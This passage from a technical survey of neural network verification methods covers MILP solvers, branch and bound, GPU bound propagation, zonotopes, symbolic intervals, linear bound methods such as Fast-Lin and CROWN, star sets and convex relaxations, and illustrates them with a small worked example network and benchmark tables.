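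Sherlock starts from a sample input and looks for the highest output within the surrounding linear piece of the network, where every ReLU keeps its state. This local search is fast but can stop at a local maximum. Sherlock then uses a MILP solver to check whether any input gives an output at least a small amount δ above the current value. If so, local search resumes from that input. If not, the true maximum is less than δ above the current value, and the search ends. Sherlock finds the minimum output the same way.

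Suppose Sherlock starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0 in the toy network, with δ = 0.1. Both ReLUs are inactive there, so the output is 0 throughout that region and local search cannot improve it. The MILP solver searches for an input with y ≥ 0.1 and might return x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, where y = 1. Local search then follows y = 2·x1 up to x1 = 1, where y = 2. Finally, the solver shows that no input reaches 2.1, which proves the property y ≤ 2.5.

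Each call to the MILP solver still takes exponential time in the worst case, and Dutta and colleagues listed a faster replacement for the MILP step among their goals. They compared Sherlock with Reluplex and applied Sherlock to control and classification problems.

### MIPVerify

MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, extended the MILP approach to much larger networks. Its main innovation is progressive bound tightening. For each ReLU, it first computes l and u by interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds. If these already show that the ReLU is stable, tighter bounds would not improve the encoding, so MIPVerify solves linear programs to get tighter bounds only for the remaining ReLUs. It also tightens bounds on the classifier's output scores progressively, and drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

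None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code. Tjeng and colleagues therefore estimated the value of each feature by removing features from their own program one at a time. The task was to determine, for every MNIST test image, whether a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs was robust at ε = 0.1. Times are averages in seconds per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Total | Mean cases explored | Timeouts |
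|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start, without interval arithmetic | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds that cover all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant per neuron in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

The third version uses bounds that hold for every possible image, not only those within 0.1 of the test image. The verifier can compute most of these bounds once and reuse them for every image. The computation takes about an hour, which the table leaves out. But the bounds are so loose that the solver has to explore hundreds of cases. The encoding in the last row, which Cheng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti, and Dutta and colleagues had used, is more than a thousand times slower.

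For this network, MIPVerify found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images, counting the 1.89% that the network misclassifies without any change, and proved the other 95.62% robust. This was the first exact adversarial error rate for an MNIST classifier. Until then, the best attack had succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best proofs had failed to show robustness for 5.82%. The attack had therefore missed about 27 of the 10,000 test images. It missed many more at larger radii. For a network trained to resist changes of 0.4, the attack succeeded on 39.22% of the images, while MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 48.98%.

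Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change on small networks that classify digits, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper instead of running it on their own machine.

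The largest network in the study was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, the classifier was not useful, because it misclassified 72.93% of the test images even without any perturbation. A large part of what MIPVerify established was therefore that the classifier's answers were wrong.

### Networks that are easy to verify

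Much of MIPVerify's success here was due to how the networks had been trained. All the large networks in the study were trained with procedures designed to make classifiers robust. The networks trained in the ordinary way had two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or at most 60 ReLUs.

The table compares four MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. "Relaxation-based" training uses a linear or semidefinite relaxation of the network to compute an upper bound on the worst-case error, and minimizes that bound. Adversarial training fits the network to examples produced by an attack.

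| Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Classes ruled out, of 9 (mean) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation-based (linear), large network | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Relaxation-based (linear), small network | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, same small architecture | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Relaxation-based (semidefinite), one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

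The smallest network was the hardest to verify. Run time depended much less on the total number of ReLUs than on the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of wrong classes the bounds could rule out in advance. Even the CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had only about 1,900 unstable ones per image.

This stability holds only for perturbations that the network was trained to resist. In the small relaxation-based network, the number of unstable ReLUs rose abruptly once the radius exceeded 0.102, just above the 0.1 used in training. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen that supplies test problems for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable ReLUs.

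Many weights in the 500-neuron network were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its second to zero. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. MIPVerify could now show that at most 18.26% of the images had adversarial examples, down from 30.81%. Most of that improvement came because it could determine whether more of the images had adversarial examples. The share of images for which it found adversarial examples rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%.

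Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) built both observations into training in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They encouraged sparse weights and added a penalty for each ReLU,

−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are its bounds over the permitted perturbations. The product l·u is negative if the ReLU is unstable and positive if both bounds lie on the same side of zero, so reducing the penalty pushes ReLUs towards stability. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable problems tractable, and the stability penalty then cut verification times by a further factor of 4 to 13. The method helps only engineers who can still train the network. It does nothing for someone who has to verify a finished one.

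### One framework for SMT and MILP methods

Reluplex, Planet and the MILP solvers come from different research traditions, but they all split a problem into cases and use a relaxation to discard cases early. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, describes them all as forms of branch and bound, which optimization researchers have used since 1960.

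The method first rewrites the property as a condition on a single number. For y ≤ 2.5 in the toy network, that number is 2.5 − y, and the property holds if its minimum is not negative. The program keeps a list of subproblems and computes two bounds on the minimum for each, a lower bound from a relaxation and an upper bound from running the network on a concrete input. If the lower bound is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the program discards it. If the upper bound is negative, the concrete input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the program splits the subproblem and continues.

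In the toy network, the relaxation gives y ≤ 3 at the start, which is not enough. Splitting on h1 and then, in one branch, on h2 completes the proof:

| Case | Formula for y | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | h1 + h2 | 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | h2 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active | x1 + x2 + h2 | 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

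The proof has three final cases, or leaves, instead of the four combinations that plain enumeration would check.

Verifiers differ in how they choose the next subproblem, how they split it and how they compute the bounds. Reluplex splits on ReLUs that it has repaired too often, and it searches for a concrete counterexample by making these repairs. Its relaxation replaces the sloping top of the triangle with the looser limit y ≤ u, which gives only y ≤ 4 for the toy network. Planet also splits on ReLUs and uses the full triangle, but it computes the triangles only once. A MILP solver splits on the variable a, which has the same effect as splitting on a ReLU.

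A verifier can also split the input set. Restricting x1 to [0.5, 1] in the toy network narrows the inputs of both ReLUs to [−0.5, 2]. The new triangles give y ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1), which is at most 2.4, so the property holds there. The pieces [0, 0.5] and [−1, 0] give bounds of 1.8 and about 1.33, so this proof also has three leaves. The proof works only because the verifier recalculates the triangles for each piece. With the original triangles, the bound at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 remains 3 however finely the verifier divides the square.

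### What the comparison found

Bunel and colleagues used the framework to build new verifiers from the best parts of existing ones. The most successful, BaBSB, splits the input set. It uses a fast, rough bound to estimate how much splitting along each input variable would help, splits along the best one, and then recalculates all the triangle relaxations with linear programs.

On 188 ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours per query. BaBSB settled 98.40% within one hour and matched Reluplex's final success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Part of that advantage may come from software, since Reluplex and Planet used a free linear-programming library while the new methods used the potentially faster Gurobi.

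Other comparisons isolate the cause better. A version called reluBaB, which uses the same kind of split and the same relaxation as Planet but recalculates the triangles after each split, did far better on these networks. BaBSB spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, against 0.0015 for Planet, but needed so many fewer subproblems that it was faster overall. Its choice of input variable alone reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold compared with always halving the longest side.

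These conclusions did not hold for images. An MNIST network has 784 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network, so splitting one pixel's range has little effect. The extended study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, tested the verifiers on queries that a MILP solver could settle within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB settled none of them in that time. For reluBaB, recalculating every triangle now took too much computation.

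The team therefore designed BaBSR, which splits on ReLUs and needs much less computation per case. A single backward pass through the network scores every unstable ReLU by estimating how much splitting on it would improve the bound. BaBSR splits on the ReLU with the highest score, updates the triangles with bounds that are quick to compute, and solves only one linear program per case.

On a robustly trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR outperformed the MILP solver at every level of difficulty. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was much better on easy queries but slightly worse on the hardest, possibly because its scores become less accurate after many splits. The MILP solver was clearly best on a set of artificial networks with strongly correlated neurons, where changing one ReLU affects many others and BaBSR's scores are of little use. No verifier was best on every network,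 and users could not easily tell in advance which would suit theirs.

### The move to graphics processors

By this point, solving the linear programs had become the bottleneck. Each took 0.17 seconds on the smaller MNIST network, which allowed about 20,000 cases an hour, and several seconds on the larger one, which allowed fewer than 2,000. Bunel and colleagues suggested using graphics processors (GPUs) to compute tight bounds quickly.

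Later verifiers replaced most of the linear programs with bound propagation, which computes bounds for each layer from those of the layers before it. Its main operation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process a large batch of subproblems at once. The bounds for a single subproblem can be looser than those from a linear program, but the verifier processes many more subproblems in the same time.

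α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, works this way. Its developers describe in the VNN-COMP 2026 report how they adapted bound propagation to branch and bound. A split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which simple bound propagation cannot use in full. Their β-CROWN algorithm builds these conditions into the calculation, and the verifier improves its relaxations by gradient ascent, much as a training program improves a network's weights. It also adds cutting planes, extra constraints of the kind that MILP solvers use to tighten a relaxation. For smaller networks it still calls a MILP solver, which it supplies with its own tight bounds.

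Ten of the thirteen tools in that competition ran on machines with GPUs. The runner-up, vibecheck, has a new GPU-based branch-and-bound solver, and Wehbe and Bak created the whole tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Faster hardware has not removed the exponential growth in the number of cases. Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for six recent image classifiers, all trained to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (4.99%) timed out. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, 14.33% did.

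## Propagating sets and bounds through the layers

The bound propagation inside verifiers such as α,β-CROWN began as a standalone verification method. The program starts with the whole input set, rather than searching for a bad input, and computes a simple set that contains everything the first layer can output. It then does the same for each later layer, using the previous layer's set as the input. If the final set lies inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

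Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, based their verifier on abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis from the 1970s. Its user first picks an abstract domain, a family of shapes that are easy to store and compute with. Each operation f then needs an abstract transformer f#, which maps shapes to shapes so that

if x ∈ S, then f(x) ∈ f#(S).

Transformers that satisfy this condition can be chained, so a sound transformer for each type of layer gives a sound verifier for any network built from those layers.

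The choice of domain determines the balance between precision and speed. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference in precision with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). A box around them also covers five other points with whole-number coordinates, a zonotope (a symmetric shape with slanted sides) covers three others, and a general polyhedron covers only one. But computing with polyhedra is so slow that AI2 took several days when using them on the smallest networks in the study.

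### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new bounds are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is exact for a single neuron.

The error comes from adding the ranges of related neurons as if the neurons were independent, which is how the toy network got its range of [0, 4]. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, the true range of 2x − x is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

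This error multiplies from layer to layer, even without ReLUs. In a linear network where every layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, two layers double the original inputs, so ten layers multiply them by 32. But the intervals widen by a factor of 2 at every layer, or 1,024 after ten, so the computed range is 32 times too wide.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids this by recording what neurons have in common. It describes each neuron by an expression

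α₀ + α₁e₁ + … + αₚeₚ,

in which every noise symbol eᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. Different neurons share the same symbols, so when a layer adds two neurons, opposite terms cancel as they should. All linear operations are exact, and only the ReLUs introduce error.

AI2 handled an unstable ReLU in a generic way. It cut the zonotope at z = 0, set the neuron to zero on the negative side, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced this procedure with a direct formula in DeepZ, the verifier that they introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output becomes

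λz + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

with a new noise symbol e. On a graph of output against input, this is a band between two parallel lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that Planet and the MILP solvers use, and the lower one passes through the origin. Among all bands with parallel sides that contain the ReLU, this one has the smallest area.

In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and μ = ½. The expressions for the two hidden neurons are

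h1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½ + ½e₃, h2 = ½(x1 − x2) + ½ + ½e₄.

Adding them cancels x2 and leaves y = x1 + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper bound of 3 is better than the interval bound of 4, but still too high to prove y ≤ 2.5. The lower bound of −1 is worse than the interval bound of 0, because the band includes negative values that a ReLU never outputs.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on brightening, which may raise any pixel brighter than 1 − δ to any value up to 1. This allows a much smaller set of inputs than a perturbation radius of δ, because the other pixels stay fixed and no pixel gets darker. For one image of an 8, δ = 0.085 leaves 84 of the 784 pixels free to change. The team combined ten images with six values of δ to get 60 properties per dataset.

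On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties using intervals and 43 using a single zonotope. It proved 45 when it kept up to 64 zonotopes, so that it did not always have to merge the two sides of a ReLU. Reluplex proved none within an hour per property, although it refuted some. AI2 also analysed convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support. The largest had about 53,000 neurons. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per property on the MNIST convolutional network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 one.

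The team also used AI2 to compare defences, measuring how far an image could move in the direction a standard attack would choose before AI2 could no longer prove that its classification stayed the same. The average distance was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for adversarial training with a stronger, multi-step attack. These guarantees do not cover attacks that move the image in any other direction.

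DeepZ was faster and more precise than AI2. Its tests used the standard perturbation radius for all pixels, and the results below are for the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius ε | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
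| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which is designed to make robustness provable, so the table does not show how DeepZ would do on ordinarily trained networks of this size. The run time rises with the radius because a larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol.

### Symbolic intervals and splitting the input

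*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that tracks dependencies by writing each neuron's lower and upper bounds as formulas in the network's inputs. A stable ReLU either leaves the formulas unchanged or replaces them with zero. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal sets the lower bound to 0. It keeps the upper formula if it is positive over the whole input set, and otherwise replaces it with a constant, its largest value over that set.

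In the toy network both ReLUs are unstable, so their bounds become the constants 0 and 2, and y again lies in [0, 4]. The formulas help only when the input set is small enough to make ReLUs stable. For x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5], both ReLUs are active, so the formulas add up to 2·x1 and give the exact range [1, 2]. Plain intervals give the wider range [0.5, 2.5].

ReluVal therefore cuts the input set in half whenever its bounds are too loose, and analyses each half separately. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece, which may be a counterexample. Splitting lets even plain intervals prove y ≤ 2.5 for the toy network, with seven boxes. To decide which input to cut first, ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. If the output only rises or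 only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting eventually removes the error. If every input range is cut into N equal parts, the overestimate is at most

2L·w/N,

where w is the width of the original input set and L limits how quickly output intervals widen as input intervals do. But covering a set with d inputs this way takes Nᵈ boxes. Halving every range once produces 32 boxes for an aircraft network with five inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST network.

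The method worked well on the aircraft networks. This table lists the ten properties from the Reluplex study, and each time is the total over all the networks tested for that property.

| Property | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
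| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the speed-up varies enormously. ReluVal's total time for all ten properties is only about a sixth of Reluplex's, mainly because property 2 took almost as long as it had with Reluplex. Some of the gain may also come from hardware, since ReluVal spreads the pieces over many processor cores and Reluplex is hard to run in parallel. Still, ReluVal settled property 7, which Reluplex never had. Symbolic formulas were essential to this and cut the running time by 99.99% compared with splitting using plain intervals.

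Splitting also shows where a property holds. In one test, ReluVal checked whether a network advises "strong right" at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. It split the range into about 262,000 pieces and found that the advice is always "strong right" up to 6,402 feet, with counterexamples beyond that. ReluVal also found counterexamples to all 40 false properties tested on the aircraft networks, while a leading attack started from 50 random inputs found them for 24.

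The results for images were much weaker. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust to changes of one grey level per pixel and 721 to changes of two. The number fell quickly towards zero as the changes grew to five levels. ReluVal's successor Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keeps linear formulas instead of constants at unstable ReLUs and can split on ReLUs as well as on inputs.

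### Linear bounds traced back to the input

Fast-Lin, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses the same band as DeepZ but works backwards from the output. It bounds each unstable ReLU between two lines,

u/(u − l)·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l).

To get an upper bound on the output, Fast-Lin writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and Fast-Lin repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The final expression has the form A·x + c. Over all x within ε of x₀ in every entry, its maximum is

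A·x₀ + c + ε·(|A₁| + |A₂| + …),

so no optimizer is needed. Other ways of measuring the perturbation change only the last term.

For the toy network, the upper lines are h1 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The lower lines give y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, so the range is the same as the zonotope's. The two should agree, since both methods use the same band. Singh and colleagues also found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of images robust on a network with 610 hidden neurons, and that DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

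Splitting helps here too. If x1 lies in [0, 1], both ReLU inputs lie in [−1, 2] and the slope of the lines becomes ⅔. The bound is then y ≤ ⅔(2·x1 + 2) ≤ 8/3. This is still more than 2.5, so proving the property takes one more split, at x1 = 0.5.

The lines require l and u for every hidden neuron. Fast-Lin gets them by treating each layer in turn as if it were the output layer. To certify an image, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. If the bound is positive, no perturbation within ε can raise the wrong class's score above the correct class's. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the bound stays positive.

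*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. The lower line can be a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. A zonotope's two lines must be parallel because it describes the neuron by one expression with one slope.

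The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. In the toy network u = |l|, so slopes 0 and 1 leave equal areas. CROWN's rule picks a = 1 and gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2, which is worse than Fast-Lin's −1, while a = 0 would give the exact minimum of 0. The rule did better on large networks, increasing the certified radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, though it took roughly twice as long. Because no fixed rule always picks the best slope, α,β-CROWN now optimizes the slopes for each query.

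DeepPoly, from *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), expresses much the same idea in terms of abstract interpretation. It stores an interval and two linear bounds for each neuron, and traces the linear bounds back through earlier layers. It also has rules for max-pooling. Singh, Gehr and colleagues report that DeepPoly is more precise than earlier verifiers and still scales to large networks. They also gave the first proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same when an image is rotated. They divided the range of angles into small parts because a rotation changes many pixels in a coordinated way, and a single box around all the rotated images would be far too large.

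GPUPoly, a later GPU version of DeepPoly, is as precise as the original and much faster on most networks, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*. Work on efficient implementations continues in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) and *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### Sigmoid and tanh

The backward calculation also works for activation functions other than the ReLU, as long as they lie between two known lines over the interval [l, u]. CROWN supplies such lines for the sigmoid, tanh (a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1) and the arctangent.

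All three curves bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If l and u are both positive, any tangent to the curve is an upper bound, and the straight line between the curve's two end points is a lower bound. If both are negative, the two lines swap roles. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it at a point d ≤ 0. No formula gives d, so CROWN finds each d by binary search. If d would lie beyond the end of the interval, CROWN uses the line between the end points instead.

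For a sigmoid with inputs from −2 to 2, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at an input of about 0.92. Its upper and lower lines both have a slope of about 0.204 and are only 0.055 apart. DeepZ uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the input range, here 0.105, so its lines are flatter but 0.34 apart. They stay within the sigmoid's true output range of 0.12 to 0.88, whereas CROWN's lines extend from 0.06 to 0.94.

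The more general bounds took only about 20% longer to compute than those for ReLUs. For MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius was 0.026 with ReLUs, 0.021 with the sigmoid, 0.014 with the arctangent and 0.012 with tanh. Each figure comes from a different network, so the differences may reflect how robust the networks are as well as how tight the bounds are.

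### Why the bounds loosen, and what they cost

The gap between the upper line and an unstable ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For a neuron whose input ranges from −r to r, this maximum gap is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the gap. A larger input set also makes more ReLUs unstable, and each one adds another gap. The total error can therefore grow faster than the perturbation radius.

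Depth makes this worse because the gaps in the first layer widen the computed input ranges of the second, which makes more of its ReLUs unstable and their gaps larger, and so on through the network. The table shows this effect in the Fast-Lin results, averaged over 100 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong class. The true minimum change lies between the certified radius and the smallest change that an attack found.

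| Network (layers × neurons) | Certified radius | Attack | Ratio | Fast-Lin time | Linear programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 s | infeasible |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 14 | 26 s | infeasible |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 | 37 s | infeasible |

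The certified radius was almost three quarters smaller for the four-layer MNIST network than for the two-layer one, but the attack needed about as large a change to the input in both cases. Looser bounds, rather than lower robustness, therefore probably explain most of the difference.

Linear programming was 133 and 47 times slower on the first two networks, and its certified radii were only about 10% larger. Weng and colleagues also compared certified radii with exact ones on networks small enough for Reluplex to compute the exact radius. With two layers of 20 neurons, the exact radius was 0.078. Fast-Lin certified 0.031, and solving a linear program for every neuron raised this only to 0.032. Nearly all of the gap came from relaxing each ReLU separately, so solving the relaxation more precisely could not close it.

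Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of neurons and the size of a change is the sum of the changes to all inputs. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a list. It builds a network with one input per set, so that changing the output with a small perturbation amounts to covering the list with few sets.

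Matrix multiplication is the main work in all these methods, so the amount of computation they need is easy to compare. In the table, each layer has n neurons, the network has d inputs, and p is the number of noise symbols.

| Method | Range of y in the toy network | Operations to bound layer k |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | about n² |
| Symbolic intervals (ReluVal) | [0, 4] | about n²·d |
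| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] | about n²·p |
| Linear bounds (Fast-Lin) | [−1, 3] | about k·n³ |

Propagating intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Linear bounds take more computation in later layers because each new layer requires a trace back through all the earlier ones. For CROWN, Zhang and colleagues give a total time on the order of m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. Neither method takes exponential time, which is their main advantage over complete verifiers.

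### Exact sets

Between 2017 and 2019, Xiang, Tran and Johnson developed a method that propagates sets through a network exactly. A linear layer turns a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, into another polytope. A ReLU cuts the polytope where the neuron's input is zero and flattens the negative part onto the plane where the neuron's output is zero. This leaves two polytopes, so after all the layers the reachable set is a union of many polytopes.

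Ordinary polytopes are awkward for this purpose. Some operations are easy when the program stores the polytope as a list of inequalities and others when it stores the corners, and converting between the two is slow. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) credits star sets with avoiding the conversion. A star consists of a centre c, a list of direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a set P of linear constraints, and it stands for all points

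c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ with (a₁, …, aₘ) satisfying P.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the algorithm. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the directions by W, adds b to the centre, and leaves P unchanged. At an unstable ReLU, the program makes two copies of the star. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to the first copy and z < 0 to the second, then sets that neuron's entry to zero in the second copy's centre and all its directions.

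In the toy network, the square becomes two stars at the first ReLU and four at the second, matching the four regions found by hand. The largest value of y on these four stars is 2, so this method proves y ≤ 2.5, which none of the single-pass methods could do. The same stars can also be checked against any other output property. Because their constraints refer to the original inputs, the part of a star that violates a property identifies every counterexample in that region.

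The difficulty is that each unstable ReLU can cut every existing star in two, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, and each star requires linear programs to find which of the next layer's ReLUs are unstable. In practice, many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs are impossible, and a good algorithm never creates stars for them. *SyReNN* (2021) points out that an early exact method enumerated all 2ⁿ sign patterns in every layer anyway. It also cites a theoretical result that the number of linear pieces in a randomly initialized network can be expected to grow only polynomially with the number of neurons. This may not hold for trained networks.

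On the aircraft networks, exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex and more than 70 times faster than the same team's earlier polytope method, according to Urban and Miné. An approximate version, which was about 118 times faster than Reluplex, keeps a single star by relaxing each unstable ReLU instead of splitting on it. With the usual triangle relaxation, it would give [0, 3] for the toy network. *NNV* (2020) describes a tool that offers both versions and applies star sets to control loops. A later method using face lattices, which record how the corners, edges and sides of a polytope fit together, outperformed Reluplex, Marabou and exact star sets on the aircraft networks.

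## Convex relaxations and training networks to be provable

DeepZ, Fast-Lin and CROWN enclose each ReLU between two lines because that keeps the calculation fast. Planet and the MILP solvers use a tighter enclosure, a triangle, but must solve a linear program to use it. Work from 2017 to 2019 established how tight the triangle's bounds can be, and produced ways to train networks so that even crude bounds on them are tight.

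### The triangle and its linear program

Suppose a ReLU has input z between l < 0 and u > 0, and output h. Its graph consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). A convex set that contains the graph must also contain the line segment between any two points on the graph. If a verifier knows only the bounds on z, the tightest convex enclosure is therefore the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which the relaxed MILP encoding also produces. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, which approaches zero as either bound does.

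Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program. For a classifier, the program minimizes the correct class's lead over a wrong class. For the toy network, the linear program has a maximum of 3, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. At that point the triangles allow each hidden neuron to output 1.5, although the real ReLUs each output 1.

To tighten the triangles, Ehlers's Planet adds the negation of the property to the linear program, uses the program to recompute every neuron's range, and builds new triangles from these ranges. In the toy network, the added condition is y ≥ 2.5. Since the triangles give y ≤ 2 + x1, x1 must be at least 0.5. The new triangles for that part of the square give y ≤ 2.4, as in the earlier example of splitting the input set. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5 and proves the property without a split. However, each round needs two linear programs per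 neuron.

### Bounds without a solver

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solutions give bounds on the optimal value of the first. Each bound comes from multiplying the first program's inequalities by non-negative weights and adding them up. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the best bound, but any permitted weights give a valid one.

In the toy network, adding the top edges of the two triangles gives y ≤ 2 + x1 ≤ 3, the best possible bound. Worse weights bound each ReLU's input by 2 separately and give y ≤ 4. Both bounds are true, so a program can guess the weights and still produce a proof.

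*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed that a single backward pass through the network produces suitable weights. The pass resembles backpropagation and amounts to the backward calculation of Fast-Lin and CROWN. Each choice of slopes for the lines below the unstable ReLUs corresponds to a different permitted solution of the dual. Wong and Kolter chose the same slopes as Fast-Lin, while CROWN's rule gives another choice. Linear bound propagation is therefore a quick way to find a good, though usually not optimal, solution of the dual.

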